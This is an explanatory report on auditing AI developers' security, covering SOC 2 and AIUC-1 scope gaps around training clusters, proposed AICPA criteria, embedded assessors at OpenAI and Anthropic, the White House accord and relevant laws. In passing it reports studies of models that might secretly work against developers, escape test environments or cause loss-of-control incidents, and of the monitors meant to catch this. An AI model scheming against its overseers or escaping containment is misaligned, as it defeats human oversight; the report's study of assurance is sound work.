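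The same article raises a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. For ISO certificates, different organisations write the standard, audit the company and accredit the auditor. The article compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

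AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses caused by certified agents. This is a better safeguard than most certifiers can offer, but it works only for losses that the policies cover. For example, a customer-service agent's policy may not cover the theft of weights from a training cluster.

In October the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" seems too strong for a company that develops models, because the company chooses which system SOC 2 covers and which agent AIUC-1 covers. It could complete both assessments without an auditor seeing its training cluster.

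### The AICPA's proposed criteria

The current SOC 2 criteria don't specifically cover training data or model weights. One general criterion, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures, and an auditor can reasonably apply it to a new training dataset or a retrained model. The AICPA last revised the criteria's explanatory notes, called points of focus, in 2022. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two additions on change management, one about software patches and the other about keeping systems available.

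In late October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria and asked for comments by 15 January 2027. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports new points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. That list does not include model weights, although the general access criteria would still apply to them.

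The new points would not be strict requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, because the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. A developer with no control against data poisoning might therefore receive an unqualified opinion, if the auditor accepted its other controls as sufficient.

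If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. A company that reports on calendar years and waits for the deadline might not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029. Varner (2026), writing for Schellman, cautions that the text could still change.

In November, the AICPA followed with a second proposal, to update the criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Readers learn from this description what the auditor looked at, so better criteria could make omissions easier to spot. They would help less if the company had left a training cluster outside its system from the start.

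### Were auditors improvising?

In an August 2026 note, the Cloud Security Alliance argued that auditors were improvising because they had no AI-specific criteria. The draft the AICPA published two months later suggests this was at least partly right, since the AICPA would have little reason to add points on data poisoning if the existing text already covered it. Audit firms had also been drawing up their own lists. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* proposes controls for model drift and corrupt training data under the existing category of processing integrity.

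But auditors have always had to adapt general criteria to particular systems. They can test who can read a folder in the same way whether it holds payroll records or model weights, and they can test code approvals without knowing anything about machine learning. The note is more convincing about poisoning, where each auditor has to decide which checks are sufficient, so two auditors could test very different things and sign identical opinions.

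The Cloud Security Alliance also has a stake in the argument, because it publishes its own AI Controls Matrix and lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry. An auditor who wanted AI-specific guidance in August could already have used the matrix's auditing guidelines, though these are loose. The profession already knew that criteria covering AI were coming, because KPMG was advertising a webcast on them.

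A reader has to check the auditor's tests to see whether any of them deal with data, training code or weights, because she can't tell from the criteria listed in the report.

### A clean report that leaves out the training cluster

Suppose the example company sends a customer a SOC 2 Type II report for 1 January to 30 June, with an unqualified opinion and no exceptions. The customer wants to know whether the company's models are safe to rely on, including whether somebody could have tampered with them during training.

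She starts with the title and the scope paragraph, which name the "Model API System", the service through which customers send requests to the company's models. She can't tell from these whether model training is included, so she reads the system description. It lists the servers that answer requests, the customer database and the service's code. She searches for "training", "cluster", "checkpoint" and "dataset" and finds only a sentence about staff training.

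The list of suppliers is another clue for her, because it names the cloud provider that hosts the service but not the firm that rents the company its training cluster. Such reports also commonly exclude the suppliers' own controls, a practice called carving out, so she would need the cloud provider's report too.

The tests described in an audit report show what its findings cover. One control reads "Two people approve each change before it takes effect", which sounds like the company's rule for training code. The auditor tested 45 changes and found no exceptions, but she selected them from 1,310 changes to the code for the service. The population did not include the 1,240 changes to training code made in the same six months. Six of those had no approval, but the report is still accurate because its test did not cover them.

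The servers that answer requests need a copy of the weights, and the auditor's tests of access to those servers still support the claim that outsiders could not easily read that copy. The tests give no assurance about the copies in training storage, which also holds the checkpoints.

The company may have omitted the cluster for ordinary reasons, since customers buy the service and including the cluster would make the audit longer and more expensive. According to *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the underlying weakness is that the audited company controls both the system boundary and the choice of auditor. It also warns that auditors who work quickly and keep their clients happy win repeat business. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, published in the AICPA's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy, urges reviewers to watch for risks as firms take on more of this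 work.

Omitting the training cluster from the audit would be hard to defend if the company trains its models on customers' conversations, because customer data would then leave the audited system and enter a cluster that no auditor has examined. The customer can check the privacy policy to see whether the company does this.

She can then ask the company which audit reports cover the systems where it trains models and stores checkpoints. If none do, she can ask for direct evidence, such as the results of refusal tests on the training storage, or ask that the next report include the cluster. If the company can't answer, its own list of systems may be incomplete.

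### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

LiteLLM's SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate did not prevent the March attack. The attack doesn't indicate whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, because it is a single case and the work behind both documents is disputed.

A useful comparison would need the breach rates of certified companies and of similar companies without certificates. Similar companies are difficult to find. Companies usually seek certificates because large customers demand them, and those companies tend to have bigger security budgets and more data worth stealing. The bigger budgets would make certificates look more effective than they are, while the more valuable data would make them look less effective. Certified companies may also report more breaches because their better logs help them notice more. An attack on a system outside the certificate's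 scope would also count as a breach at a certified company.

Measuring the effect of certification would also require a large sample. Suppose 3% of uncertified companies suffer a breach in a year and certification lowers this to 2%, a substantial benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 3,800 companies in each group. There are far too few developers of advanced AI models for that, so any statistical evidence would have to come from other industries, where attackers want different things and few companies own a file as valuable as a set of model weights.

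Insurers are better placed to collect such evidence because they learn of losses that victims don't publish. If AIUC insures enough agents, it could compare claims on agents that narrowly passed its tests with claims on those that passed easily. The results would concern agents in use. Because AIUC would have a commercial interest in them, an outsider would need to see the claims data to check the results.

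## External assessors at the largest AI developers

A customer who finds that the example company's audit left out the training cluster can ask for a wider audit or buy from another company, but most people affected by the largest AI developers can do neither. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic started letting outside specialists work inside their offices. They and four other companies also promised the White House that they would hire external auditors.

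### The argument for outside checking

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models, using confidential information. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer gains when findings about its own controls are favourable.
2. People outside the company cannot see the evidence.
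3. Experts could judge the evidence if the company gave them access.
4. Those experts would report what they found, whether or not the company liked it.

If all four hold, outside experts can give the public justified confidence that the company cannot give by itself. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which assess or certify AI and would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice.

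Although a developer has an interest in good news about its security, it also bears much of the loss if its weights are stolen, so it has good reason to find out whether its controls work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published unflattering accounts of their own incidents. But each company decided what to publish, when, and how to describe it, and the pressure to report good news mostly affects those decisions.

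Few people dispute that the evidence is confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping it confidential: some of the information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Critics focus on whether the experts are good enough and whether they are free to speak.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that there are too few competent assessors. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in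 the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had about 144 working hours on site between them. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at a minute each would have taken more than 1,160 hours.

Brundage and colleagues reply that organisations can pool their experts, and that accreditation would help the field grow. For security controls at least, a better reply is that much of the work needs no rare expertise. Any competent penetration tester can check whether an account that isn't on the access list can read a weights file. The shortage of experts is more serious where the assessor must judge a machine learning question, such as whether a dataset review would catch poisoning.

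Giving assessors access can also endanger the secrets that the controls protect, since an assessor with an employee's permissions is another insider who could leak them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic feared evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors work and barring an assessor from working inside two developers at once.

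Giving external assessors access to sensitive information carries a risk, but a manageable one. Companies already show such information to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Assessors can also test access limits with a dummy file, without holding the model weights.

A harder objection is that auditing could turn into box-ticking, a danger Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The allegations against Delve concern SOC 2 reporting, which already had professional standards, licensed auditors and peer review. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing public companies. No such body exists for AI, so the objection still stands.

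Auditors paid by the companies they assess may also hesitate to risk losing them as clients. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for new ways of paying auditors, but do not consider the problem solved.

An assessor who takes no fee still depends on the developer for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting their report on OpenAI. To their credit, they disclosed this pressure, and they stood by their findings, but readers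 cannot tell how much it changed the report.

Working inside the company adds a social version of the same problem. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. A developer or its assessors could rotate the people assigned, as bank supervisors rotate the examiners they station at large banks. Rotation takes time, since each newcomer has to learn the systems.

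### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an assessment need to know how much of it relies on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade the evidence behind an assessment. RAND's security levels instead describe the attackers that a system should stop, so a company could claim a high RAND level on weak evidence.

| Level | What the assessor works from | What she can conclude | Status |
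|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited confidential information, much of it taken on trust | Mostly properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
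| AAL-4 | Evidence that holds up even if the company is trying to deceive her | The company has not deceived her on anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose the example company claims that only listed accounts read its weights between January and June. An assessor at the lowest level might read the log the company supplies and run refusal tests on the storage system it identifies. With AAL-2 access, she might also compare the log with the cluster's job history, check the cloud provider's bill for other copies, read the security committee's minutes and interview engineers. To rule out deception altogether, she would have to establish that the company has no undisclosed second cluster and that nobody rewrote the log before she arrived.

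Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and trials. Technically, someone with physical access can defeat the hardware that signs reports about the software it runs, and repeating a sample of training steps will usually miss a single altered step. Organisationally, a company would have to let outsiders monitor every machine it owns or rents, and somebody would have to staff the monitoring for years.

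Even a finding at a high level can go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checking:

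- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everybody else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

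The internal team's test resembles the part of NIST's definition of a control assessment that concerns whether controls are "operating as intended", so it can miss a faulty design, such as the instructions that led to the false police tip. The accord also sets no period for the test, so a single successful attempt could count as "working".

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no dates either. In early December the companies agreed on some with the government's task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

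| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those controls and, if possible, a meeting at which independent board members check compliance |

Auditors should be under contract a month before the minimum standards are due, but they cannot test a control against a standard that nobody has written. An auditor who waited for the standards and then wanted three months of records could not report before May. The companies set no deadline for finishing the audits, so she would not have to report even then.

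Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for a more basic omission. The accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a signatory could hire the supplier that built its test environments to judge whether those environments are isolated. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. But the omission is real, and Reuters also noted that the accord does not specify how reviewers should work.

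### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Embedded assessors work inside the company for a time.

| Assessor | Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
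| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways that its own tests missed? | METR sets its priorities within that one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training? | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

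According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI will support Apollo's work with unreleased models, saved checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour and computing power for independent tests. An outsider could get far less through a public interface.

The access OpenAI gives Transluce is still not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which limits the harm because readers can at least see what the assessors could not examine.

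OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if any other employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

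This is a serious restriction. Suppose the example company has 300 employees, six of whom know a way to read the weights without leaving a log entry. An assessor who interviews 12 people at random has about a 22% chance of meeting one of the six, and she would need 117 interviews to raise that to 95%. If the company picks the 12, the chance may be zero, even if nobody is hiding anything, because managers tend to suggest people who know the official procedure. Realistically, she will learn of the flaw only if one of the six comes to her, and they are less likely to do so if a rule brings their employer into the conversation.

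OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The critics have their own interests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who called the September promise an "awkward overpromise", is one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently fired. But Transluce has no such conflict with OpenAI, and its published terms support the critics' main point.

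### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into tiers by how much they may see and publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
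| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices.

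SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it wider rights. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also due to evaluate models, but it and Anthropic were still working out the terms in October.

These terms give METR more freedom at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI, but they may also give it more material than it can read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He recommends treating the findings as those of a pilot. METR has said that its report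 will describe the limits of its work, which may include systems the team never reached.

### Who decides what the public reads

These terms came out of a dispute over editorial control. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking it on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

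The account comes from two unnamed people, and both companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which confirms part of the account and matches the approval rule in its first tier. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full texts and said that it redacts only confidential information.

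When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments for an open-weight model in 2025, a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for review and approval. The 2026 terms are less strict than older agreements like this one, but companies can still shape a report in several ways.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The details that show how serious a risk is are often the ones a company most wants to protect, so redactions made in good faith can damage a report as much as self-serving ones.

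Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although developers usually use their newest models internally before releasing them. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the managers will read all of it.

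OpenAI's request on timing is easier to defend. In September, it asked for time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw, since an attacker can read the report too. But the delay needs a fixed end date, or a company could postpone publication indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The example company could put most of this into a contract before the work starts:

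| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Our safety controls" | The five controls, the systems where they run, and the period from 1 January to 30 June |
| Staff | The company names the people to interview | The assessor chooses, and anybody may approach her in private |
| Redactions | The company removes confidential material | The company may remove listed kinds of secret, and the report shows where and why |
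| Publication | After the company approves | 60 days after the company receives the report, whether or not it has made repairs |
| Payment | After a satisfactory report | A fixed sum in advance |

### Assessing the model or the locks

Good results from an assessment of a model's behaviour, such as whether it would deceive its developers, are poor evidence that security controls work. Assessors of those controls check whether the test environment would contain the model if it tried to escape, or whether an outsider could copy its weights. Good results there are likewise poor evidence about the model's behaviour.

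Outside tests of a model are easy to confuse with outside assessments of its developer's security because the two share a vocabulary. OpenAI has described the outside tests of GPT-5, which covered long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tests measured how well the model could attack other people's systems, so their results give no assurance about OpenAI's own defences. The Frontier Model Forum's report also concerns model capabilities and safeguards against misuse.

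Most of the external assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly arranged are of this kind. All four of OpenAI's assessors are studying how models behave or how well OpenAI notices misbehaviour. Monitoring is the closest they come to assessing a security control. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, and METR will see the monitoring records from one training run. A broader METR assessment of the monitors depends on an agreement that METR and OpenAI have not yet reached. None of the announced scopes includes dataset approval, change approval, model signing, limits on access to weights, or a test of whether the environments are now isolated. METR's earlier investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs either.

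Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the company's practices and incidents, so METR could use it to examine security controls. Whether METR does so depends on how six people divide their time. OpenAI and Anthropic may also commission private penetration tests that go much further, but the public cannot evaluate unpublished results. SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates also cover security, within the scope the company sets.

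The auditors whom the six companies hire by 31 December could fill the gap, but the accord does not guarantee that they will. Mascellino describes controls on what a model can do and where it goes, but does not explicitly mention theft. OpenAI has said that its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If those agreements count as the external audit, OpenAI could meet the deadline without any outsider testing how well it protects its weights.

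Brundage and colleagues list information security as one of the four risks an audit should cover, alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and wider social harms. Information security may be the easiest of the four to start with. Refusal tests on the example company's five controls need a dummy file, a toy model, a harmless code change and an outside server. None of these exposes a trade secret, so the objection that caused most of the trouble in October hardly applies.

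### What the law requires

Binding rules do more to make developers protect their models than to make anybody check the protection.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not require an outside audit of that security. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act allows the Commission to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

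A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show compliance in some other way. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to set a security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders, and to provide assurance that their measures meet it. The listed methods of assurance include outside security reviews, red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so an assessor of the example company would first have to ask which measures the company had replaced and why.

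California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and alteration and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law lets developers decide how much outside checking to have, but it forbids materially false statements about following the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that publishes a control it does not operate therefore risks a penalty. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires an independent audit of security controls.

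In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents that no invited assessor would see. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

Bills before the US Congress would create a federal regulator for the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December 2026.

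US defence procurement has the firmest requirement for outside checking. Under the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a contractor that handles sensitive but unclassified defence information may have to show that it meets 110 security requirements from a NIST publication. Under the programme's schedule, many new contracts have, since 10 November 2026, required certification by an accredited outside assessor, repeated every three years. The assessor works through determination statements like those in NIST's guides, and a contractor that fails a requirement can lose the contract.

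The certificate covers only the systems that handle the defence information or protect those systems. If the example company sold its model to the Defense Department and kept the department's files on a separate network, its training cluster could stay outside the assessment. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as poisoning and theft. That framework will bind a developer only when the department writes it into contracts.
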